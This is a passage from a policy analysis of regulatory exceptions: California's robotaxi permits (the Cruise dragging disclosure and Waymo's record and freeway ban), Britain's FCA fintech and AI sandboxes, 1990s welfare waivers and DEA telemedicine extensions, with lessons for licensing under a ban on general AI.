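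Cruise representatives met DMV officials the next day. In its suspension order, the DMV wrote that the video it saw at the meeting ended when the car first stopped, and that Cruise did not mention the dragging. The DMV learned about it from another government agency, asked for the full video and received it on October 13. Cruise disputed this account, saying it had shown the whole video. In January 2024 Cruise published a review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which found that Cruise staff had meant to rely on the video to show what happened, but that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing all of it clearly, and that staff who knew about the dragging did not point it out.

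On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, effective immediately. Its main reasons were that the cars were not safe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented information about their safety. Cruise could still test with a safety driver, so the suspension returned it to the first stage. The company soon stopped driverless operations nationwide. In November 2024 it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business a month later.

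The staged system worked in the sense that the DMV could withdraw permission quickly, and the consequences were severe enough to give other companies a reason to be candid. But the DMV found out what had happened only because a second agency had better information. If Cruise had dealt with one regulator, officials might have gone on believing that the car had hit a woman whom another driver had thrown in front of it and had then stopped, which would have looked like bad luck. Officials had not seen the dragging, which revealed a design fault that could injure someone else.

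A company that depends on a permit has the most to lose from reporting the events that the regulator most needs to know about. The system failed at Cruise, without many people having to lie, because employees showed officials a video, left them to notice the worst part and did not correct them when they missed it.

The 2026 rules reduce this dependence by giving the DMV some information that does not originate with the company. The DMV can demand information after a credible report from another agency, a member of the public or a publicly accessible platform, and it can suspend a company that fails to answer. Since July 2026, police officers have been able to issue a notice when they see a driverless car break a traffic law, and the company must pass the notice on to the DMV within 72 hours.

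A remaining weakness is that companies must store sensor data from at least 30 seconds before a collision, but the storage rule does not mention data from afterwards. In the Cruise case, the crucial footage came after the impact. The DMV can ask for such footage, and a safety case must describe how the vehicle responds after a crash, but it would be simpler to require companies to store data up to the point when the vehicle is parked or towed away.

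### Waymo's safety record

Waymo has since driven the kind of distance that Kalra and Paddock thought a test program could not reach. It reported in September 2026 that its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June. Across Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco, it reported 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries (841 fewer) than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths.

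This does not quite overturn Kalra and Paddock's argument. Waymo drove almost all of these miles after regulators had let it carry the public, so the evidence that would have justified the permission came from having it already. The 270 million miles were also not free of deaths, as people have died in crashes involving Waymo cars, including one in San Francisco in January 2025 in which a speeding driver hit a line of stopped traffic. Waymo was hardly to blame for that crash, but Kalra and Paddock's rate for human drivers also counts deaths regardless of fault.

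Waymo's more detailed figures, which run to December 2025, show that comparisons with human drivers are more certain for common crashes than for rare ones. Over 170.7 million miles, Waymo had about three crashes with serious injuries or deaths, compared with about 38 expected under its human benchmark. With so few crashes, the low count could partly reflect luck. The true average might be nearly nine, which would still be about three-quarters below the benchmark. For crashes with any injury, Waymo had about 122 against a benchmark of 666, and chance explains very little of a difference that large.

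Whether the benchmark is fair is harder to settle. Waymo takes its own crashes from the reports that NHTSA requires and human crashes from police records in the same areas. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. The weighting matters because taxis spend more time in busy city centers, where everyone crashes more often. Waymo also raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32 percent of injury crashes that go unreported to police, though it acknowledges that this national estimate may not fit every city. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 73 percent. Waymo does not make the correction for serious injuries, which if anything favors the human drivers.

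The benchmark represents the average driver, so it presumably includes drunk drivers and people in old cars without automatic braking. That is a reasonable comparison for judging whether Waymo's cars make the streets safer. A passenger choosing between Waymo and a sober taxi driver in a new car should expect a smaller difference in safety.

The improvement also varies by type of crash. Waymo had 96 percent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than the benchmark, but only 44 percent fewer rear-end injury crashes. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so some of the rear-end crashes may be human drivers hitting its cars. Even so, robotaxis do not reduce every risk equally, which is a reason for caution about inferring rare dangers from common ones.

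Quartz (2026) reports that the research has been peer reviewed and includes a collaboration with the reinsurer Swiss Re, but that analysts have noted that the cars travel only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped. The results are therefore weak evidence about safety on country roads or the safety of another company's technology. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes an online discussion in which Lorenzo Strigini, who studies the reliability of computer systems, defends the reasoning behind the RAND calculation but notes that it assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes. Waymo updates its software, is introducing a new vehicle and keeps moving into new places, so its early miles are only partial evidence of the safety of the car it runs today.

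On November 11, 2026, the DMV barred Waymo from California freeways after its cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones. The DMV called the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that a widely shared video had also shown a Waymo trying to pass a police traffic break, in which officers deliberately slow the traffic. It was the second halt to Waymo's freeway rides in California that year. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the restriction will stay until Waymo corrects the problems.

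Waymo's excellent crash record could hardly have predicted this, because its published comparison covered surface streets and counted injuries, which leaves out a car that drives into a construction zone without hitting anything. The DMV acted on near misses, which are more common than crashes and give an earlier warning. It did not restrict Waymo's service on city streets, where the evidence was good. The company went beyond the order by suspending freeway rides everywhere, including in Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars after California*).

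### A permanent license

California has replaced its complete ban on driverless vehicles with a ban on operating them without a permit, and no distance driven or safety record exempts a company from needing one. A manufacturer that sells self-driving cars must tell buyers that they may use the automated system only while the manufacturer holds a valid deployment permit. If the DMV revoked that permit, thousands of people could, through no fault of their own, lose the use of a feature they had paid for.

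These permits differ from the drone waivers for flight beyond line of sight because the DMV publishes its requirements and must approve a testing application that meets them. Newcomers do not have to guess what is required, as drone operators did. In that respect, the rules resemble conversion. The DMV keeps most of its discretion for deployment, where it must decide what risk is unreasonable.

There is some evidence that companies influence the terms of their own supervision. After comments on the draft, the DMV kept the two-year permits, dropped a requirement for truck companies to list every route and adopted the industry's preferred measure of system failures. But these changes also help newcomers, so they do not fit Knight and Mitchell's account of insiders defending a barrier against their rivals. The strongest opposition to the truck rules came from outside the industry. The California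 Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, promised legal action. A longer safety record is unlikely to persuade opponents who object to the trucks having no drivers.

California could eventually end the licensing, and some of its requirements may come to look excessive. Even a company with Waymo's record needs a DMV permit to change the days on which its cars run, which ordinary drivers don't need. But a software update can change a whole fleet overnight, and a car that is safe on one kind of road may not be safe on another. Waymo had driven more than 270 million miles when the DMV took its cars off the freeway. Without a permit to restrict, officials would have needed some other legal power to do that.

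## Britain's financial sandbox and its imitators

In Britain, a firm needs a regulator's authorization or registration to carry out regulated financial activities, such as underwriting insurance. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), whose 2016 sandbox was the first, usually gives participants a limited version of the ordinary license. By 2022, 57 countries had sandboxes, according to *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022). Researchers have fairly good evidence that the British sandbox helped its participants raise money, but much less evidence about whether the rules should change.

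### A license for a small test

The FCA proposed the scheme in its 2015 report *Regulatory sandbox*, promising firms a "safe space" where they could test products without immediately facing all the normal regulatory consequences. To qualify, a firm had to carry out or support financial business in the United Kingdom, offer something genuinely innovative, identify a benefit to consumers, need the sandbox to test its product, and be ready to start testing.

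The FCA admitted firms in two cohorts a year, each with six months for testing. According to the FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017), 146 firms applied to the first two cohorts and the agency accepted 50. Of these, 41 tested a product. The other nine could not, some because they failed to secure a partner they needed. Most participants were small firms or start-ups, but some were large companies.

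Each firm worked with an FCA case officer to design its test. Tests are typically short and limited to a small number of customers, according to the FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox*. Each firm also needed an exit plan so it could close the test at any point with as little harm to customers as possible. One firm used its plan after too few customers signed up.

The FCA tailored safeguards to each product. One company promised to sell a customer's house within 90 days or lend the customer 95 percent of its market value without interest. The FCA made the company hold extra capital in case it had to pay out on many houses at once. Companies that sent money abroad through digital currencies often had to guarantee full refunds if the money was lost.

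In tests of automated financial advice, a qualified adviser usually checked the software's recommendations. In one test, customers received their report immediately but were told not to act on it until a second message confirmed that the advice was suitable. The advisers served the same purpose as the visual observers on the BEYOND drone flights, so a test without harm did not show that the software was safe without them. The FCA's report did not include the number of recommendations the advisers had to correct, which would have shown how often the software gave bad advice.

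The agency had four legal tools:

- Restricted authorization is a license that covers only the test, with requirements in proportion to its size.
- Individual guidance explains how the FCA would interpret its rules for that test.
- A waiver lifts or modifies an FCA rule that is too burdensome for the test. The FCA cannot waive national or international law.
- A no-enforcement-action letter promises that the FCA will not take action against the firm over the test. The agency keeps it for cases where guidance and waivers will not work.

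The FCA used restricted authorization most often, and the vast majority of start-ups needed it. The typical participant received what Knight and Mitchell call "a sort of learner's permit". The 2017 report does not give the number of waivers, so it is unclear how often the FCA lifted a rule.

The sandbox often could not help firms with the requirements that were hardest to meet. Start-ups that wanted to underwrite insurance had to qualify as insurers, and many could not do so even for a small test. They could instead sell policies underwritten by an established insurer. Firms that wanted to run certain trading platforms had similar trouble because they needed a lot of capital. The FCA may have been right to insist on these requirements, since an insurer that runs out of money can't pay claims. But the tests could not show whether a start-up insurer with few customers could operate safely with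 less capital, which anyone deciding whether to relax the rule would want to know.

### What the evaluations found

The FCA published its own evaluation after the first year. Three-quarters of the firms in the first cohort completed their tests, and about 90 percent of those were moving toward a wider launch. At least 40 percent of those that finished received investment during or after the test. Around a third of the firms that tested substantially changed their business model before launching.

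Most firms with a restricted authorization later obtained a full one, so their exception ended in an ordinary license that firms outside the sandbox could also apply for. Deloitte's *FCA’s regulatory sandbox process brings benefits and challenges to participating firms* (2018) describes a survey in which participants broadly supported the scheme but wanted more clarity about the point of exit.

These figures have no comparison group. The FCA had chosen firms that seemed innovative and ready, and many of them might have launched and found investors anyway. The agency acknowledged that it was too early to draw firm conclusions about competition.

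Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2024) made a better comparison in *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding*, between British fintech firms that entered the sandbox and a large group of similar firms that did not. They used data on the capital these firms raised between 2014 and 2019. Because firms entered at different times, the researchers could compare the change in a firm's funding after entry with the change among firms outside the sandbox over the same period. A general investment boom would affect both groups, so it could not explain a difference between them. After entry, firms raised about 15 percent more capital, and their probability of raising any rose by 50 percent. They were also more likely to survive and obtained more patents.

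Part of the increase could still come from the FCA's selection of promising firms rather than from the sandbox itself. Comparing sandbox firms with similar firms reduces this problem, but only a lottery among applicants would remove it.

The working paper *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding* (2020) examined the reason for the increase. Smaller and younger firms gained most, and more of the money came from first-time and foreign investors, who presumably knew least about the firms. Firms gained less if their chief executive had a background in financial law. The economists concluded that the sandbox reduced investors' uncertainty and the cost of dealing with regulation. The finding about chief executives fits this well, since a case officer's advice is less useful to someone who already knows the rules. But as Allen (2025) points out in *Regulatory Sandboxes*, the economists did not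 rule out that investors treated admission as an official stamp of approval, which would also help unknown firms most.

Funding and survival show how well the participating firms did, but a firm can attract investors and survive while selling a product that is bad for its customers. Neither evaluation measured how much money customers lost or how often they complained. Cornelli and colleagues cautioned that their results do not show that sandboxes benefit society as a whole.

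Some tests did produce evidence about customers. One company converted pounds to rand and sent them to South Africa in less than an hour, at rates 5 to 50 percent better than the best alternative. In another test, customers with a savings tool saved significantly more than a comparable group without it. Such tests can show that a product is useful, but they are too small to rule out uncommon harms. By the rule of three, if 300 customers complete a test without a serious loss, the true rate of serious losses could still be as high as one in 100.

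### Whether the tests changed any rules

The FCA wrote that it would use what it learned in its policymaking and supervision, but its 2017 report does not name a general rule that it changed because of a test. Allen, reviewing ten years of sandboxes, found nothing in the empirical research about their effect on regulation more broadly. The evaluations therefore contain no count of rules changed, in Britain or elsewhere. Tests may still have led to some changes, since a regulator may revise a rule after watching several tests without recording the connection, as the FAA did with night flights.

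The FCA did learn about an obstacle outside its own rules. Banks refused to open accounts for some participants, particularly those that used distributed ledgers, the shared digital records on which cryptocurrencies run. As a result, some firms could not test as planned, and a firm without an account might not qualify for authorization. Waiving an FCA rule would not have made the banks more willing to open accounts.

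Allen doubts that sandboxes are a good way for regulators to learn. Firms that already comply with the law have no reason to apply, and firms that believe the law does not cover them also stay away. The regulator selects from the rest, often without clear criteria. It may also adopt the participants' view of the market, because it gets most of its information from them and has a stake in their success.

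Regulators may also have cheaper ways to learn. Allen cites a 2019 report by a United Nations office and a Cambridge research center, which found that regulators could answer most of the questions raised by sandbox tests without a live test. Almost two-thirds of the regulators interviewed had significantly underestimated the staff and money a sandbox would require. An advice office can tell a firm what a rule means, and not knowing this may be the main obstacle for many start-ups. But a regulator needs some kind of trial to find out what would happen if the rule no longer applied.

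Allen reports research by Doug Sarro, a law professor, on Canadian provincial regulators who admitted cryptocurrency trading platforms to a sandbox under specially designed conditions. The regulators kept using these arrangements long after the platforms had nominally left the sandbox. Despite their close contact with the platforms, they tended to act on a risk only if it resembled one they knew from ordinary securities trading, or after customers had suffered enough harm to attract public attention.

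The American Consumer Financial Protection Bureau completed its own sandbox policy in 2019, but a later office at the bureau preferred companies to petition for rule changes, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *How Regulatory Sandbox Programs Can Promote Technological Innovation and Consumer Welfare*. A successful petition changes the rule for everyone, so it avoids favoring one company, but the bureau would have to decide without having watched anyone try the new arrangement.

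### Admission as a privilege

Knight and Mitchell describe several ways admission to a sandbox could give a firm an advantage over its rivals. The firm can build a brand and a customer base while its rivals are still applying for a full license. It gets free advice from the officials who interpret the rules, while a rival has to pay a lawyer for a less certain answer. Enforcement staff may come to think of sandbox firms as the good ones and treat them more gently when something goes wrong. Requiring firms to be innovative to enter can increase the advantage, because the second firm with a similar idea may no longer qualify.

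The extra capital that Cornelli and colleagues found is an advantage consistent with this argument, but it does not show that firms outside the sandbox lost anything. Hellmann and colleagues found that the British sandbox also benefited non-participants, which suggests that its gains did not simply come at rivals' expense. The evidence from elsewhere is less clear. Ahern cites a World Bank survey in which policymakers reported mixed findings on whether sandboxes had increased competition.

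The FCA publishes an application guide that lists what counts for and against an applicant to its sandbox. It has also replaced the two annual cohorts with year-round applications, as a review of British fintech had recommended, according to King's *FCA opens up regulatory sandbox*. But someone still has to judge what is genuinely innovative, and a panel of senior officials makes the final decision. According to the FCA's *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox*, the agency cannot give detailed feedback on failed applications and has no appeal process, but Utah's financial sandbox must give rejected firms its reasons in writing. That seems a modest requirement for the FCA too, since a firm that knows why it failed can correct the problem and reapply.

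Publishing results would also reduce the privilege, because every firm could then use what the regulator had told a few. The FCA's 2017 report only partly does this. Knight and Mitchell observe that such reports contain little detailed legal analysis, and prefer the no-action letters of the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Those letters often set out the facts and the law, so other companies can judge how the agency would treat them.

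Defenders also argue that the sandbox helps small entrants compete with established banks. The funding study supports this, since small and young firms gained most. This is a good answer to the charge that sandboxes protect big companies, but not to the complaint of an equally small firm that the FCA turned away. The FCA rejected about two-thirds of applicants in the first two cohorts.

The FCA could admit more firms, but it would then have less time to learn from each. The CFPB let trade associations apply to its sandbox on behalf of others. Knight and Mitchell see this as a way to spread the benefit across a market. Allen (2019) objected in *Sandbox Boundaries* that a regulator would learn much less from a blanket exemption for an association than from working closely with one company. Both points seem right, and a regulator has to decide which matters more.

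Australia has given more weight to access. Since September 2020, a firm that notifies the regulator may begin testing after 30 days unless officials object, a form of deemed approval. The product must still meet tests of innovation and public benefit, and the regulator can remove a firm that does not qualify.

Knight and Mitchell worry that insiders will try to keep others out. This is a minor concern in the British scheme, because a test lasts months and a successful firm leaves with the same kind of license that its rivals can obtain. It would be a greater concern under a ban on general AI, which would offer no ordinary license at the end of a trial.

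### Competition between sandboxes

*Sandbox Boundaries* raises a different worry, that when many governments run sandboxes, one may relax its rules to attract companies and others may follow to get the jobs and tax revenue themselves. If the products cross borders, strict countries could suffer some of the harm anyway, which gives them another reason to relax their rules.

At the time there was little sign of such a race in Arizona, which in 2018 became the first American state with a financial sandbox. Only six firms had joined by mid-2019. They could test only on state residents, and founders often have reasons to stay where they are, such as access to skilled workers.

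Allen also expected regulators to keep what they learned to themselves. A sandbox gives officials sensitive details of a company's technology, and sharing them abroad could help the company's foreign competitors. In 2019 the FCA helped found an international network that was meant, among other things, to let companies test in several countries at once. Of the 38 applications for its first round of tests, nine passed the assessment and two reached live testing. By 2025 there had been no second round. This is weak evidence of secrecy, because applicants had to meet the criteria of every country they chose, which would have been difficult even if the regulators had shared information freely. Still, governments that made separate exceptions to bans on general AI would have at least as much reason to guard what they learned.

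### The Supercharged Sandbox for AI

The FCA has since opened a Supercharged Sandbox, which gives companies developing AI for financial services powerful computing, software, datasets and mentoring. The chipmaker Nvidia supports it, as does NayaOne, which provides the underlying platform. Participants in the second cohort can also use Anthropic's AI model Claude. Participants do not get waivers from consumer protection or money-laundering rules, according to PYMNTS's *The ‘Sandbox’ Bill Bets on Faster AI Innovation*. This distinguishes the program from AI sandboxes elsewhere that suspend rules.

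The first cohort ran from September 2025 to January 2026, and the second began in July 2026 and ends on December 31. Their projects include detecting fraud, making payments by AI agents safer and helping people who have trouble getting financial services. FCA's *Supercharged Sandbox* states that taking part does not amount to product approval.

Much of the data is synthetic, made to imitate real financial records. This protects customers, but a program that catches synthetic fraud may do worse against criminals who behave in ways the data does not include. The scheme is for experiments before live testing, so it is not a regulatory sandbox in the sense of a supervised trial on real users. The FCA's separate AI Live Testing service is closer to one. It started in September 2025 and was planned to run for 12 to 18 months, according to Finance Magnates' *FCA Launches AI Testing and Sandbox*.

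The FCA can learn from the Supercharged Sandbox what AI products do, but not what would happen without a particular rule, because every rule stays in force. The agency also has no general ban on AI in finance to relax. When it announced the scheme, the FCA said it was relying on its existing rules and avoiding additional ones for AI.

Places have become harder to get even though the scheme waives no rules. The FCA chose 22 of 132 applicants for the first cohort and 21 of 199 for the second, so the acceptance rate fell from 17 to 11 percent. Admission still gives a start-up that cannot afford its own computing a considerable advantage over a rival. The suppliers may benefit too, since companies that build a product with Nvidia's or Anthropic's tools are likely to keep paying for them.

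## Welfare and telemedicine waivers: one led to a new law, the other keeps being extended

In the 1990s, American states that wanted to depart from federal welfare rules generally had to assign families at random to the old rules or the new ones and compare the results. Studies of Britain's financial sandbox had no such random assignment. In 1996 Congress replaced the old welfare rules with a new law. In March 2020 the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) let clinicians prescribe controlled drugs to patients they had never examined in person, and it asked for no evaluation. It extended that exception four times before publishing a permanent rule on December 2, 2026. Evaluation probably doesn't explain why the welfare waivers led to a new law while the telemedicine exception kept being extended, because Congress acted before many of the waivers could have produced results, and the telemedicine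 exception lasted largely because patients had come to depend on it.

### The conditions on welfare waivers

From the New Deal until 1996, a federal-state program called Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC) paid cash to poor families. Judith Gueron, who led the research organization MDRC, says in her *Presidential Address* that Congress added Section 1115 to the Social Security Act in 1962. The section let federal officials waive parts of the act so that a state could test a reform likely to promote the law's objectives.

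Officials used this power sparingly at first. In January 1992 President Bush promised to make waivers "easier and quicker". His speech prompted a number of states to start or speed up their plans, according to Wiseman's *The New State Welfare Initiatives*. The Clinton administration approved waivers in 43 states between January 1993 and August 1996, as Rosewater, an official at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), reported in *Setting the Baseline*.

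Many of these waivers made welfare stricter. AFDC normally excused parents of children under three from work and training programs, and states could lower that age to one. Some waivers lowered it further, to 12 weeks. The standard penalty for a parent who refused to take part removed only the parent's share of the benefits, but another 23 states got permission to stop the whole family's benefits if the parent kept refusing.

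In return, a state had to evaluate its reform rigorously, usually by random assignment, and show that it would not cost the federal government more. The Clinton administration let states meet the cost condition over the life of the waiver instead of every year, so a state could spend on child care or job training early and recover the money later through lower benefit payments. States still could not use waivers to test reforms that would help families at a lasting cost to the federal budget.

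Random assignment matters because some people on welfare find work without help, so counting how many participants get jobs overstates what a program achieves. If chance alone decides who faces the new rules, and the groups are large enough, later differences between the groups show the effect of the rules. For families, this solves the problem of volunteers that ACUS raised, but the states had still volunteered. A state that asks to cut off whole families may run its program differently from one that does so only because it is required to. Families in the control group may also have heard about the stricter rules and acted as if they applied to everyone, which would make a reform's effect look smaller than it was.

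Section 1115 does not itself guarantee trials of this quality, and the welfare trials depended on officials who insisted on them. States also use Section 1115 for waivers in Medicaid, the health program for people with low incomes. Researchers cited in CHIBE's *Strengthening Medicaid Waiver Evaluations* complain that these waivers can expose large numbers of people to an untested policy, and they want more random assignment.

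### What a randomized trial could show

The method had already worked in the National Supported Work Demonstration, a specially funded trial that began in 1975 and did not test a waiver. Community organizations offered a year of structured, paid work to people who had trouble finding jobs. Gueron (2015) explains in *The Politics and Practice of Social Experiments* that ten sites agreed to admit people by lottery, although many observers had expected staff to find it immoral to turn people away at random. Researchers followed 6,500 people for up to three years. The table shows how many had a job at some point between the 19th and 27th months after the lottery.

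| Group | Offered the program | Control group | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single mothers on AFDC | 49.1% | 40.6% | 8.5 |
| Former addicts | 56.5% | 53.0% | 3.5 |
| Former offenders | 56.5% | 53.3% | 3.2 |
| Young school dropouts | 62.6% | 62.6% | 0.0 |

Only the result for single mothers was statistically significant, so chance could explain the smaller differences. An official who looked only at participants would have concluded that the program worked best for the dropouts, who were the most likely to have jobs, and worst for the mothers. Comparing each group with its control group reverses that ranking. Like the first column of this table, the FCA's figures on how many sandbox firms went on to launch cover only participants, with no control group for comparison.

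### How much the evidence shaped the 1996 law

The 1996 law replaced AFDC with Temporary Assistance for Needy Families, which gave states fixed grants. The law ended the unconditional entitlement to benefits, set tougher work requirements and limited how long a family could receive federal money.

The trials plausibly influenced the law. Gueron cites several writers who think that welfare experiments had an unusual effect on legislation. The Congressional Research Service's *Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF)* (2013) says that research supported the law's emphasis on placing people in jobs quickly and its limits on counting education as work. Rosewater reported that many policies from the waivers later appeared in the law.

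But Congress could copy a policy from a waiver without knowing whether it had worked. The Supported Work trial, which began in 1975, took five years to produce findings. Washington and Wisconsin began their welfare waivers in January 1996 and Texas began its waiver in June, according to dates compiled by HHS. The law passed that August, when those states could hardly have known whether their reforms had helped anyone keep a job. The number of people on welfare had fallen by 20 percent in four years, and waivers were one possible cause, but the Council of Economic Advisers' *Explaining the Decline in Welfare Receipt, 1993-1996* (1997) appeared nine months after the law passed.

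The waiver condition also seems to have mattered less than one might expect. In *Fighting for Reliable Evidence* (2013), their history of the welfare experiments, Gueron and Rolston give it only limited importance in the most influential evaluations. Gueron calls it a mistake to think that federal leverage over waivers explains why randomized trials flourished. She says she is not an impartial observer, and because she spent years persuading states to join trials, she may well give persuasion more credit than federal pressure. But her account fits the dates, since the best-known method and some of its results were available long before most of the waivers.

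Politics better explains why Congress passed a law at all. A writer in the Institute for Research on Poverty's *Informing the welfare debate* expected the pace of waiver requests to lead to the "eventual dismantling" of the existing system even if Congress passed nothing. Once 43 states had permission to depart from the federal rules, there was little point in keeping them for the rest. Employment trials also could not settle whether poor families should have a right to support, or whether states should control the money. The evidence probably helped shape the work requirements, while politicians decided on the grants and the time limits for other reasons.

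The law let states continue their waivers until they expired, and finish the evaluations even where the new rules permitted everything the states were testing. Some trials therefore continued after Congress had made the decision they might have informed.

### The four telemedicine extensions

The telemedicine waiver is an exception to the Ryan Haight Act of 2008. Congress named the law after an 18-year-old who died of a Vicodin overdose. He had obtained the drug from an online pharmacy, with a prescription from a doctor who had never examined him. The act generally requires a clinician to examine a patient in person once before prescribing a controlled drug remotely. After that, the clinician can prescribe remotely to that patient for as long as the treatment is legitimate.

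DEA suspended the requirement in two letters in March 2020 because of the pandemic. Strictly speaking, this was a carve-out, because it covered every DEA-registered clinician and nobody had to apply. The suspension applied to stimulants such as Adderall, which are in Schedule II, the most tightly controlled group of drugs that doctors may ordinarily prescribe. Patients could also get buprenorphine, a treatment for opioid addiction, after a telephone call.

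The exception would have ended with the public health emergency in May 2023. The dates and reasons for each extension below come mainly from DEA and HHS's *Fourth Temporary Extension of COVID-19 Telemedicine Flexibilities for Prescription of Controlled Medications* (2025), which also describes the earlier extensions.

| Published | Extended to | Main stated reasons |
|---|---|---|
| May 10, 2023 | November 11, 2023 (a year longer for patients already in a telemedicine relationship by then) | Prevent lapses in care while the agencies reviewed comments on proposed permanent rules |
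| October 10, 2023 | December 31, 2024 | Consider the comments and two days of public listening sessions; give patients and clinicians who relied on telemedicine a smooth transition |
| November 19, 2024 | December 31, 2025 | Finish a new proposal, then under White House review; give clinicians time to prepare |
| December 31, 2025 | December 31, 2026 | Avoid a "telemedicine cliff", an abrupt loss of access before a permanent rule was ready |

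To extend the exception, the agencies had to determine that it was consistent with effective controls against diversion, meaning the movement of prescription drugs to people who misuse or sell them. Their main reason was that each extension was short and only continued existing terms. This argument was plausible in 2023 but is odd for an exception that will have lasted six years and nine months by the end of 2026. In the fourth extension, the agencies estimated patients' savings at $17.2 million but did not estimate diversion or overdoses.

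The agencies also issued the last three extensions without inviting public comment, saying that too little time remained before the exception expired, although they had set the expiry dates themselves. They had, however, already received tens of thousands of comments on the permanent rules.

### Why the permanent rule took so long

DEA and HHS proposed two permanent rules in March 2023. Both would have limited what the exception allowed, according to Animashaun's *Temporary Rule Extends Telemedicine Flexibility* (2023). The agencies received 38,369 comments in a month, many asking for changes. In May, DEA said it needed six months to "find a way forward" (quoted in HSToday, *DEA, SAMHSA Extend COVID-19 Telemedicine Flexibilities for Prescribing Controlled Medications*). DEA sent a new draft to the White House in June 2024 and published it on January 17, 2025, three days before the new president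 took office.

The new draft would have created a special registration for telemedicine. But it would have limited telemedicine to half of a clinician's Schedule II prescriptions and required the clinician and patient to be in the same state for those drugs. DEA received another 6,475 comments. Each proposal would have taken away something patients and clinicians already had, and DEA needed another extension to consider their objections.

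DEA issued two narrower permanent rules that January, one for buprenorphine and one for Department of Veterans Affairs patients. It postponed them until the end of 2025, and even then clinicians had little reason to use them because the temporary exception imposed fewer requirements.

DEA's obligation to act predates the pandemic. The 2008 act provided for a special registration, and in 2018 Congress gave the government one year to issue the rule in the SUPPORT Act, an opioid statute. DEA missed that deadline by about seven years but granted exceptions in the meantime, as the FAA did when its drone rules were late.

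The final rule takes effect on January 1, 2027. *Telehealth Stimulant Prescribing Survives the DEA's Final Rule* (Kuntz, 2026) reports that DEA dropped the 50 percent cap, the same-state requirement and a separate registration for telemedicine companies. Clinicians can register to prescribe less tightly controlled drugs, but only clinicians in seven specialties, including psychiatry and pediatrics, can qualify to prescribe Schedule II drugs. A family doctor who prescribes Adderall by video to adults he has never examined will apparently have to see them in person or refer them to another clinician.

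DEA (2026) presented the rule as an end to "recurring temporary extensions", but the old terms continue until August 15, 2027, because DEA does not expect to open applications until June. Clinicians who apply by August 15 can keep prescribing while they wait for an answer.

The final rule in effect converts the temporary telemedicine exception into permanent policy, but the most useful reporting starts after that decision. According to DEA's *Special Registrations for Telemedicine and Limited State Telemedicine Registrations* (2026), pharmacies must begin reporting data on these prescriptions in 2028, and clinicians must begin in 2032, almost 12 years after the exception began.

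### How reliance keeps an exception going

The first extension included a sensible plan for phasing out the exception. It would have closed the exception to new patients in November 2023 and given existing patients another year to find a doctor they could see in person, so fewer people would have depended on it. A month before that November deadline, the second extension kept the exception open to everyone.

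By 2024, suddenly ending the telemedicine waiver would have affected many people. DEA and HHS cited unpublished data from 258 health care organizations, whose clinicians wrote about 44.6 million prescriptions for controlled drugs that year, more than 7 million of them without first examining the patient in person. *New DEA rule changes how you can get Xanax, Adderall via telehealth* (Backus, 2026) quotes Sid Khurana, a psychiatrist in Las Vegas, who said that a patient in rural Nevada might have to drive six hours to continue treatment.

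The agencies had also just seen a related exception lapse. Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older people, stopped covering many telemedicine visits on September 30, 2025, when Congress let its own pandemic-era exception expire. Telemedicine visits under traditional Medicare fell by 24 percent in the first 17 days, and Congress restored coverage after 41 days. The drop was enough to make another lapse look reckless, though it is a better measure of disruption than of harm because it doesn't show how many patients saw a doctor in person instead.

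If officials let such an exception lapse, patients lose their prescriptions within weeks, and everyone knows which agency is responsible. Renewing it may lead some people to become addicted or sell their pills, but without an evaluation nobody knows how many, or whether an in-person visit would have prevented it. Dan Reck, who runs a company that treats opioid addiction, warned DEA in 2023 that some telemedicine-only providers could become "buprenorphine mills". Officials can easily set aside a warning like that when thousands of identifiable patients are about to lose their treatment. The lack of evidence therefore favors renewal, and each renewal gives more patients time to become dependent on the exception.

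DEA and HHS were aware of part of this problem. Their *Second Temporary Extension* (2023) says they kept it short to avoid encouraging investment in new telemedicine companies that might enable bad prescribing. The *Third Temporary Extension* (2024) repeats this reason, but the fourth omits it. After the government has renewed an exception three times, a company has good reason to expect a fourth renewal, whatever the official end date.

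Renewing the exception may still have been right, because a patient who takes Xanax every day should not have to stop when an agency is late with its paperwork. But reliance shows only that people use the exception and would find it hard to lose. They would rely on it just as much if telemedicine prescribing were causing many overdoses that nobody had counted.

Many of the welfare waivers put recipients under stricter rules, so some recipients would have welcomed a lapse. The states had more to lose because they had redesigned their programs, but they also had to produce evidence in exchange for the waivers. Clinicians using the telemedicine exception had to follow the ordinary prescribing rules but did not have to give DEA data on how their remote patients fared. Neither arrangement required anyone to decide on the underlying rule once results came in. DEA had to act before each expiry date,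 but it could always grant another extension unless the law fixed in advance what would happen at the deadline.

A trial is also much easier to start before people rely on an exception. Families in the welfare control groups stayed under the rules they already knew. To create a control group in 2024, DEA would have had to deny some patients a service that everyone else could use, and perhaps take it away from people mid-treatment. In 2020 it could have compared two kinds of follow-up for new patients, although few officials would have had time to design a study in the first weeks of a pandemic.

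The same problem could arise under a ban on general AI even if the authority admitted only a few developers. One developer allowed to serve the public could have millions of users within months, and those users would object to losing the system whether or not anyone had shown it to be safe.

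## Recombinant DNA and gain-of-function research: exceptions to a scientific moratorium

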